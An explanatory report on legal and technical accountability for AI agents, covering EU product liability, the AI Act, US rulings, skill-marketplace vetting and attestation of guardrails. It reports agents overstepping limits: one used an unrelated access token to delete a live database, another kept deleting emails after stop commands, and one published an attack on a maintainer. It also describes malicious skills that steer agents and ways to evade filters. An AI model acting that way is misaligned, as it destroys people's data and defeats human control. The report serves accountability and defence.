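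An agent's operator might show identification to a registrar and receive a credential. The agent would then present proof of the credential to GitHub, which would learn that a real, registered person is responsible but not who it is. If the agent defamed someone, the victim would ask a court to order disclosure, and the registrar would reveal the name only if the court agreed. The proof can look different at each service, so companies cannot use it to combine their records. Two organisations could each hold half of the decryption key, so neither could identify anyone alone.

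A cruder form of escrow already exists. GitHub has an email address for each account, and model suppliers usually have payment details. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order one of these companies to identify the account holder. This takes time and money, and may produce only a throwaway email address. A registrar that checked identification in advance would make the result more reliable but would not make the lawsuit cheaper.

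Privacy advocates have reason to distrust any large store of identities. From 2007, South Korea required users of its biggest websites to verify their identity before posting. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one internet company. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, having found no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. Cryptographic escrow would keep names from the websites, but the registrar would still be an attractive target for hackers. Its protection also depends on the courts, since judges in some countries would order disclosure whenever the government asked.

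Limiting escrow to agents that could do serious harm would keep the store smaller. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted for agents that make financial transactions or contact real people. An agent that only reads public web pages would not need a credential, but one that publishes articles about named individuals would. An agent can move from one category to the other during a task, as MJ Rathbun did when it went from fixing code to writing about the person who had rejected its code. The service would therefore have to check for a credential when the agent publishes.

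Escrow also requires the operator to take part. An operator who intends harm could pay another person to register, steal a credential from a poorly protected machine, or use a registrar in a country that ignores foreign court orders. The simplest option would be not to register, since an open-source harness will run without a credential. The operator would then lose only access to services that require one.

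## Deciding who is legally responsible

Finding an agent's operator gives an injured person somebody to sue, but a court will award compensation only if the law makes that operator responsible. Suppose the shop also prints photo books from pictures its customers upload. An employee tells the agent to free up storage, and the agent deletes a folder containing Anna's only copy of her wedding photographs.

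A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

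### What a claimant has to prove

Anna could sue for negligence, but she would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the deletion, and that she suffered a loss the law compensates. In a product liability claim, she would have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. The claimant normally bears the burden of proof, so Anna loses if the evidence is missing.

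An opaque agent makes only some parts of the claim harder to prove. Anna can easily show that the photographs are gone. She may also be able to show that the shop was careless by pointing to decisions people made outside the model, such as letting the agent delete folders without approval and keeping no backup. It is much harder to show that the model's supplier was careless, because most of the evidence about how the supplier trained and tested the model is private.

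Even with that evidence, the supplier might prove to have been careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent still deleted the photographs, Anna would bear the loss.

Causation may be the hardest part. Suppose the log is incomplete, and an expert estimates a 45% probability that the model caused Anna's loss, 35% that a third-party skill did and 20% that the shop's instruction did. In an English or American civil court, a claimant generally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. None of the three explanations is more than 50% likely, so Anna could lose separate claims against the supplier, the skill's author and the shop, even if it is certain that one of them caused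 her loss.

### Software as a product in the EU

Manufacturers in Europe have been liable for defective products without proof of carelessness since the 1980s, but it was unclear how far this covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or on a remote server. Both the company that develops the software and any other company that puts its own name on it count as manufacturers.

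Under the European Union's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The court has to consider the product's foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to learn after its release. The directive's recitals, which explain its articles, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A warning that the agent may make mistakes does not make a defective agent safe.

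The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover a volunteer who publishes a free skill. If a company builds that skill into an agent it sells, the company is liable for the skill's defects. Supplying free software can also count as a commercial activity, for instance if the supplier collects users' personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

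The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first enter service there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May made the start a day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An agent released before the cutoff could still come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, because that makes it a new product. A few bug fixes would probably not be enough.

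A directive works through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, 12 other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that Germany's new law would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

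If her country misses the deadline, Anna generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. She may also have a claim against the state for the delay, but neither option would help her as much as a national law that covers software.

### Evidence a court can compel

Anna still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive gives her several ways to do so without understanding the model. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document or attends a hearing. The judge can also require the defendant to present the evidence clearly, which may mean compiling a new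 document instead of handing over thousands of raw log entries.

If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if Anna shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Deleting customers' photographs might count as an obvious malfunction if nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but less clearly so if staff had told it to free up storage.

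A further presumption applies to complex products. If the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, Anna needs to show only that it is likely. The European Union's recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Anna can benefit from the presumption without explaining why the model is opaque. The defendant can contest the difficulty or rebut the presumption, for instance with a log proving that an employee deleted the folder by hand.

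The benefit depends on the national standard of proof. Many European courts normally require a high degree of probability, so having to show only that a defect is likely helps claimants there. In Ireland, where claimants already need to show only that a defect is "more likely than not", the change may make little difference. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive because countries are not supposed to depart from it.

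Disclosure also covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". OpenClaw deletes its log files after 24 hours by default, so a shop could truthfully tell the court it has nothing to hand over. The presumption against a defendant who fails to disclose might then not apply, because the shop would not be withholding anything. Anna would have to rely on the presumption for complex products or on national rules about destroyed evidence. She should therefore ask the shop, on the day she discovers the loss, to preserve its records.

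A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. A supplier might try this defence if a hidden backdoor caused the deletion. It would be less convincing for an ordinary mistake, since researchers have known for years that agents sometimes take destructive actions. Finland does not allow the defence.

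### Which losses count

The directive protects people but not companies, and it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not for professional use. Anna's wedding photographs are covered. If the agent also deleted a professional photographer's client pictures from the same server, the photographer could not claim for them under the directive. PocketOS could not have claimed for its database either.

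Anna may not receive much. If the shop can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost to her, the European Union's recitals suggest she has suffered no material loss. If a specialist can recover them for €600, she can claim the €600. If they cannot be recovered, she can claim for their sentimental value only as far as her national law compensates non-material losses.

The directive excludes purely financial losses, which matters for agents that shop or trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive would not help someone whose agent simply lost their money. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses themselves. Such customers would have to rely on contract law, banking rules or negligence.

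### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies, with fines for breaking them, but it does not itself entitle Anna to compensation. It can still help her case, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule. The recitals to the Product Liability Directive mention a product that lacks legally required logging.

The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses the system professionally. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that it records events automatically and a person can oversee it effectively. The deployer must assign that oversight to someone competent and follow the provider's instructions.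 Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

A shop's customer-service agent is unlikely to be high-risk, so none of these duties would apply to it. The Act would not require it to keep a log, so Anna could not argue that it was defective for lacking a legally required one. A more general duty does apply, because the agent deals directly with people. Its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

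In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of this. The table gives the dates that matter most for agents.

| Date | Duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, oversight and other high-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
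| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |

The first date comes from Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the next two from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, and the last from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. So for the next year, even an agent that screens job applicants can operate in the EU without the log that the Act will later require.

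Under the Act, someone who uses an agent for a purely personal, non-professional activity has no duties as a deployer. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home therefore does not have to keep logs or supervise it, however much harm it could do. Free and open-source AI systems are also largely exempt, unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or trigger the transparency duties. Developers of open-source general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they can skip some technical documentation unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An operator can therefore build an agent from free components without anyone having a legal duty to keep records of it.

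### Blaming the AI

An operator might argue that the agent acted by itself. Air Canada tried this after its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

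The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the information accurate. It did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than an action such as deleting files, but its reasoning would fit Anna's claim against the shop. According to DLA Piper (2026), a German court also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party, but allowed an appeal.

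California has put a similar rule into law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the model's supplier, the author of a skill and the shop.

However, AB 316 does not make any of them liable. A defendant can still produce evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other people's share of the fault. The supplier could therefore blame the shop's skill, and the shop could blame the supplier's model, as long as neither blamed the AI's autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Arguing that the deletion was unforeseeable could backfire. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI as foreseeable evidence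 of poor safeguards.

The most important recent ruling on an agent's actions came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over access to Amazon's website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

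On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court held Amazon was unlikely to win under the main federal anti-hacking law because "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" was the customer, not Perplexity.

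The ruling could move some legal risk from suppliers to the people who use their agents. But the court ruled only on a temporary order and a single legal term, and the case has gone back to the lower court. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) notes that the judges stressed the limits of their decision. Because the customers had asked the agent to shop for them, the ruling does not settle who is responsible when an agent does something its user never asked for.

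### Anna's photographs under three hosting arrangements

Anna can sue the shop for breach of contract, no matter how it runs its agent. Her photographs show identifiable people, so she may also have a claim under the GDPR, which treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. If the shop broke that law and she suffered damage as a result, the shop has to prove that it was not in any way responsible. The GDPR claim may well be her best one, because it does not depend on finding a defect in the agent.

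The table shows what the Product Liability Directive could add if her country has put it into law and the agent is new enough to be covered.

| Arrangement | Whom Anna could sue under the directive | Evidence a court could compel | Where the claim is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted agent | The vendor, and perhaps the shop if it put its name on the agent | The vendor's prompts, logs, test results and model version | The vendor shows that the agent did what the shop told it to |
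| Self-hosted agent with a remote model | The model supplier, any commercial harness or skill author, and perhaps the shop | The shop's logs and settings, and the supplier's test results and any saved prompts | Nobody can show which part was defective |
| Fully self-hosted agent | Perhaps the shop, and perhaps the model's developer | The shop's logs, settings and copy of the model, and the developer's test results | The shop kept no logs, or no defendant counts as a manufacturer |

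The claim is simplest when a vendor hosts the agent, because a single manufacturer supplies both the harness and the model. In the earlier example, the expert thought there was a 45% chance that the model was at fault and a 35% chance that a skill was. If the vendor supplied or authorised the skill, Anna can add the two and argue that there is an 80% chance that the vendor's product was defective, without having to find out which part failed.

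The vendor would reply that the agent followed an instruction to free up storage. Anna could argue that the public is entitled to expect an agent to ask before it permanently deletes customers' files. If the court agrees, the shop's vague instruction does not reduce the vendor's liability to her, because the directive does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party contributed to the damage. The vendor's contract with the shop cannot limit Anna's claim either.

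When the shop assembles the agent itself, the 80% splits up again. The model supplier can say that its model only wrote a command, which OpenClaw's harness ran without anyone's approval. OpenClaw's developers might fall under the open-source exclusion, and the skill's author might be an anonymous volunteer. Anna would prefer to treat the shop as the manufacturer of the whole agent. The directive offers some basis for this, since its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use".

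If a court accepted that argument, it would no longer matter to Anna whether the model or the skill had failed. The shop would reply that installing free software and writing a few instructions is not developing a product. No court has decided the question under the new directive. The answer may depend on how much the shop built, since an agent with ten custom skills looks more like a new product than one with its default settings.

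Anna's choice of defendants also affects what evidence she can get. The directive's disclosure rules bind the defendant, but national law determines what a court can demand from anyone else. If she sues only the shop, she may not get the supplier's copies of the prompts. If she also sues the supplier, she can ask for them, but she may have to pay the supplier's legal costs if she loses.

When an agent is fully self-hosted, the model's developer has no record of the run, so its documents can show only what it knew about the model in general. The developer may also argue that it released the weights free of charge and outside any commercial activity, though a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services would find this harder to argue. If the shop substantially changed the model's risks by fine-tuning it, the shop may become the manufacturer of the modified version,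 and the developer can argue that the original was safe.

The claim is weakest if the operator is a private person. Suppose a neighbour runs a home-made agent as a hobby and it deletes Anna's photographs from a folder the two of them share. The neighbour did not put a product on the market or into commercial service, so the directive does not apply. Anna would have to prove that the neighbour was negligent, and she could not use the directive to get the logs.

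### Why reputational harm is different

The directive's list of losses does not include damage to reputation. Even if the MJ Rathbun agent was defective, Scott Shambaugh could not have used the directive against whoever ran it unless the attack had caused him a medically recognised psychological injury. A victim of such an attack normally has to sue for defamation, and that claim depends on what the agent published about them.

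The law treats words differently because a statement can harm someone and still be lawful. In a defamation case, the court must decide whether the statement was false, whether it was fact or opinion, and how to protect free expression. Anna, by contrast, does not have to show that deleting her photographs served no public interest. The remedy for defamation may also differ, since a correction or an order to take the statement down can matter more to the victim than money.

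The defendant's state of mind is especially hard to prove when an agent wrote the statement. In the United States, a private individual must generally prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An operator who never read the post can deny knowing what it said. A private victim could still argue that it was negligent to let an agent publish articles about named people without review, which is again a human decision outside the model.

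A German court avoided this difficulty in June 2026 by treating an AI's output as the company's own. Schneier reports that the court held Google liable for false summaries in its search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court also rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Google both supplies the model and publishes the summaries, so the ruling does not settle who the speaker is when one company supplies the model and a stranger runs the agent.

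### Who should pay

Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, much as a company must honor contracts its employees sign in its name. Strict operator liability, a stronger version of this idea, would make the operator pay for any harm the agent causes, even if the operator was careful. Anna would then have to prove only that the agent deleted her photographs and that the shop ran it. Because the operator also chooses what the agent can access, liability would give the operator a reason to restrict deletion and keep backups.

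The strongest objection to holding the operator liable is that it would pay for faults it could neither see nor repair. A shop that runs an agent on a remote model cannot inspect the model's weights or test for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. The supplier could fix the fault for every customer at once, but would have less reason to do so if the customers paid for the harm. The shop could try to recover its money from the supplier, but it would have to prove that the model was at fault, and the supplier's contract may limit the amount.

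Supplier liability would put the cost on the company best able to improve the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the financial incentive to find risks before a release. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the idea has support across American politics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The administration thinks existing law is enough to hold them liable.

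The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose a narrower rule for developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

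The European Parliament had a similar argument in October. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but it withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want them back. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But neither the Act nor the Product Liability Directive would compensate someone who has lost money to an agent.

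A better objection to supplier liability is that the supplier does not decide what the agent can do. The same model can do more damage in an agent that can delete a company's storage than in one that can only draft text. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see how people use it or disable the copies they have downloaded. If such developers had to pay for every misuse, they might stop publishing weights, and outside investigators would lose the easiest way to examine a model without its supplier's permission.

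Shared liability is meant to avoid both problems, but the result depends on how the parties share it. Suppose a court values Anna's loss at €10,000 and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the operator, 30% to the supplier and 20% to the author of a skill. If each pays only its own share, and she can find neither the operator nor the skill's author, she receives only the supplier's €3,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full €10,000 from the supplier, which then has to pursue the others for €7,000. The Product Liability Directive applies joint and several liability when several parties are liable for the same damage.

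Joint liability is the better default for agents that companies sell, as long as a supplier pays only when its own product was defective. Suppliers object that the company that is easiest to find would pay for everyone else's mistakes, which is a fair objection, particularly if the operator switched off the safeguards. But dividing the loss exactly requires evidence about what each component did, and with an opaque agent that evidence is often missing. When it is, joint liability makes a company that helped cause the harm bear the loss.

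It works only if the victim can reach at least one liable party who can pay. A hobbyist who combines a free harness with an open-weight model may leave the victim with nobody to collect from. The directive allows, but does not require, EU countries to compensate people who cannot recover their losses from anyone liable for a defective product, preferably without using public money.

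## Holding self-hosted agents to account through the services they depend on

A court may be unable to identify an anonymous hobbyist, but the hobbyist's agent still depends on other people. Somebody else usually wrote its harness and many of its skills. A supplier may run its model, and a hosting company may rent out the machine the agent runs on. To harm a stranger, the agent usually needs an account on an email service, a shop or a site such as GitHub. Each of these parties can set conditions or withdraw its service without waiting for a lawsuit, but none of them sees everything the agent does.

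### The harness and its defaults

OpenClaw's maintainers cannot see what a particular copy does or switch it off. They influence operators mainly through default settings, which many people probably never change.

Singapore's IMDA described these settings in May 2026 as "permissive by default". By November, OpenClaw's documentation called them "conservative defaults". The two descriptions are partly about different things, since the maintainers had tightened the rules on who can reach the agent but still let it run commands without approval and outside a sandbox. They also offer a command that checks whether an operator's settings have become less safe.

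One exception to the November defaults is OpenClaw's container images, packaged copies often used on servers, which accept connections from other machines unless the operator changes the setting. Exposed copies of OpenClaw had been common earlier in the year. The security blogger dstreefkerk, in *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw*, cites a count of more than 30,000 reachable from the internet in February, and later scans that found more than 220,000.

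Maintainers also decide what they will treat as a fault. According to its guidance, OpenClaw does not protect users of the same gateway from hostile ones, so a shop whose staff distrust each other would have to set up separate gateways.

When the maintainers fix a fault, the fix protects only operators who install it. IMDA reports that by late April 2026 the tracking service OpenCVE listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw. More than 100 were rated "high" severity and more than 10 "critical", meaning a remote attacker could easily take full control without logging in. The total partly reflects how many researchers were looking, and the maintainers had released over 100 updates by then. But an operator who dislikes a safeguard can delete it, because the code is open, or switch to another harness.

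### Vetting skills

The skill marketplace ClawHub can examine every skill submitted to it and identify the account behind each one. It can also block a skill, attach a warning or ban the publisher.

IMDA's figure of more than 800 malicious skills in February 2026 does not show how common they were. According to dstreefkerk, the 341 that Koi Security found first made up about 12% of a sample of 2,857 skills. The security company Snyk found malware or backdoors in 13.4% of a different sample.

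ClawHub responded by scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub bundles each skill's files and uses a hash of the bundle to check whether VirusTotal has already analysed it. If not, VirusTotal scans the bundle and a language model summarises what the code does. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily.

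Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One began with a command that installed a password-stealing program, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files that large. Another company had exposed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

A skill called money-radar posed as a financial adviser. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's server and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so scanning the skill's files again would not have revealed what the agent was about to recommend.

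After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned the accounts. In June, ClawHub announced that Nvidia would help with screening. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells protection against such threats, and its five examples do not show how many malicious skills remained. But they support the warning in OpenClaw's own announcement that a harmful instruction in ordinary language will not match a virus signature.

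ClawHub's control largely ends once an operator installs a skill. Some early malicious skills scheduled tasks that kept contacting the attacker's server after the operator removed the skill. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious OpenClaw skills, proposes that each skill declare the permissions it needs and that the agent ask for confirmation before individual actions. The harness would have to enforce both measures. Operators can also bypass ClawHub by installing skills from elsewhere or writing their own.

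### Cutting off the model

The supplier of a remote model sees the agent's prompts. It can also require payment details, proof of identity and agreement to its terms, and it can close the customer's account.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported using this power against a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built an attack framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and aimed it at about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over ten days, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. As the model supplier, it could detect the campaign even though the group controlled the framework, but a few intrusions had already succeeded.

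How long a supplier keeps prompts determines what it can later show an auditor. According to dstreefkerk, OpenAI keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default, and some organisations can arrange for it to keep none. Keeping none protects the shop's customers but removes an independent copy that an auditor could compare with the shop's log. The terms of MiniMax, a Chinese supplier, let it use confidential information to improve its algorithms, and dstreefkerk found no published agreement on how it processes customers' data.

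An operator can also send requests through a service such as OpenRouter, which passes them on to many suppliers. The supplier may then know only that the request came from OpenRouter.

Losing an account with one supplier is often a minor setback, because an OpenClaw operator can choose another in the settings. MJ Rathbun's operator was already switching between several suppliers. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't cut off their access to it.

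### Server hosts

A hosting company knows who pays for a machine and which addresses it contacts. The company can usually switch the machine off or copy its disk, and a copy might preserve transcripts that the operator would rather delete.

The clearest example of this power predates AI agents. In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled large networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but recovered over the following months as spammers moved elsewhere.

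Hosts do not always act that quickly. Unit 42 found that a server used in the first malicious-skill campaigns was still working more than three months after researchers published its address.

An agent on a home computer has no hosting company. The home's internet provider can link an IP address to a subscriber, but it cannot read encrypted traffic and has no copy of the computer's disk.

### Platforms where agents act

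A platform can act against an agent that does harm there, whatever model the agent runs. GitHub, for example, can see an account's comments and code changes, limit how fast the account works, or suspend it.

WhatsApp used its terms this way in January 2026, when it barred general-purpose AI assistants from its business tools. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their assistants from WhatsApp, but a shop could still use an agent to answer its own customers.

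Such a rule works only if the platform can recognise the agent. According to dstreefkerk, some operators connect OpenClaw to WhatsApp through unofficial software that breaks WhatsApp's terms. An agent working in its user's own browser can look like a person, and a suspended operator can open another account. Going to court may not help either. An appeals court lifted the order Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping assistant.

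### Employers and governments

An employer can ban an agent from its devices and check for it. The signs dstreefkerk lists include a program named "openclaw", its configuration folder, and traffic to OpenClaw's website. Related harnesses use different names and are easier to miss.

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned bodies warned staff against using OpenClaw on work devices and some personal ones. dstreefkerk cites a Bloomberg report that the restrictions extended to state-run banks. There was no national ban, and local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were at the time offering subsidies to companies building on the same kind of software.

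Singapore has been less restrictive. IMDA advises against using the open-source version in mission-critical systems or for financial transactions and sensitive personal data, but encourages careful experiments. Employers can make rules like these binding on their staff, but not on a hobbyist who uses a private computer and account.

### What Singapore recommends

IMDA's case study draws on the experience of Singapore's technology and cybersecurity agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Three of its recommendations would particularly help an auditor.

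Operators should give each agent its own accounts and credentials. If the shop's agent has its own database login, the database's records will distinguish the agent's actions from the manager's. IMDA also suggests hiding these credentials from the agent. The agent would send a placeholder with each request, and a separate program would replace it with a short-lived credential from a secure store. A malicious skill that read the agent's files would then find only placeholders.

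Operators should enforce approvals through the system as well as the prompt, because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first. As a test, IMDA suggests asking the agent to "clean up the folder". The agent should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. The operator should also refuse approval and check what the agent does next.

Finally, IMDA wants logging and stop controls kept out of the agent's reach, and an incident described by dstreefkerk shows why. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her Gmail inbox. It began deleting old messages and continued after she sent stop commands from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. The model processed her commands as more text to interpret, but a separate control could have cut off the agent's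 access to Gmail.

IMDA presents these as practices that users "can consider adopting", and the case study sets no penalty for ignoring them. Other parties could still make them compulsory. For example, an employer could refuse to run agents under staff logins, and an insurer could decline to cover a shop whose agent can pay refunds without approval.

### Proving which code an agent ran

A platform or customer that imposes conditions on an agent needs a way to check that the agent meets them. The operator can claim that every email passes through a safety filter, but an outsider cannot inspect the machine. Remote attestation addresses this with hardware that can report which program it started.

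Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for OpenClaw. It works as follows:

1. The operator loads a published program, which includes the safety filter, into a protected area of a computer. The hardware prevents other software from reading or changing this area.
2. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
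3. The operator adds the private parts of the agent, such as its instructions. The measurement does not cover these, so they can stay secret.
4. A customer sends message x. The program runs the agent and the filter, produces reply r, and computes d = Hash(x, r).
5. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and d. The key it uses traces back to the chip maker or cloud company.
6. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published program, and recomputes d from the message and reply.

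The measurement would not match if the operator removed the filter before loading the program, and d would not match if the operator rewrote the reply afterwards. Jin and colleagues tried both and also altered the report itself. Their checks caught all 210 attempts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the outsider can send a random number for the hardware to include in its report, which stops the operator from reusing an old report.

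A valid report proves that the published program handled this message and produced this reply, but not that the reply is safe. In a test by Jin and colleagues, one of the filters they used recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest operator can also study the published filter and find ways around it. If the private part of the agent can run commands inside the protected area, it might bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting that part to text such as prompts, which would rule out many skills.

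Their agent took about a third longer to respond on average, mostly because of encryption and extra network steps. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8. They used a remote model, GPT-5.1, so the report covered the harness and its call to the supplier but not the model.

To prove which open-weight model answered, an operator would have to run the model on protected graphics chips too. Researchers disagree about how much that slows a model down:

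- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight for a model with 229 billion parameters. Standard software without their adjustments could lose 30% to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not measure the time taken by attestation itself.
- Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's older H100 chips.
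- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that two smaller models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more text without protection than with it. Turning protection on therefore cut output by about 15% and 17%.

The differences probably come from the software settings, chips and workloads as well as the models. The overhead of protection seems manageable for a company that already rents such chips, but a hobbyist with a home computer would need different hardware.

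Attestation is also less convincing to an outsider checking the operator's honesty if the operator keeps the machine at home. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone fits a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots and uses it to extract secrets. Both require physical access, so a guarded data centre offers better protection.

An operator can also run one agent with attestation for customers and another without it to harass people. The first agent's reports would be genuine but would not cover the second. Outsiders cannot tell whether an agent that provides no report has a filter, so attestation restrains unwilling operators only where a platform refuses agents without it.

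### What insurers cover

An insurer can ask for evidence before covering an agent and again when the operator makes a claim. Whether an existing policy covers an agent's mistake depends on the policy's wording, which insurers are still changing.

Cyber policies usually require a security event such as a break-in. The shop's forbidden €400 refund might not count as one, because the agent used a payment tool the shop had given it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that most insurers were clarifying how their policies applied to AI instead of adding exclusions. The insurer QBE said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident caused by an AI. Some in the industry were discussing exclusions for losses that one model causes at many companies at once, or for expensive decisions by an agent that is working as designed.

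General liability insurance is moving towards excluding AI risks. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional clauses that American insurers can add to standard policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. That last category normally includes defamation, so a business with this clause might have no general liability cover if its agent published an attack like MJ Rathbun's. In July, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the clauses. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability cover.

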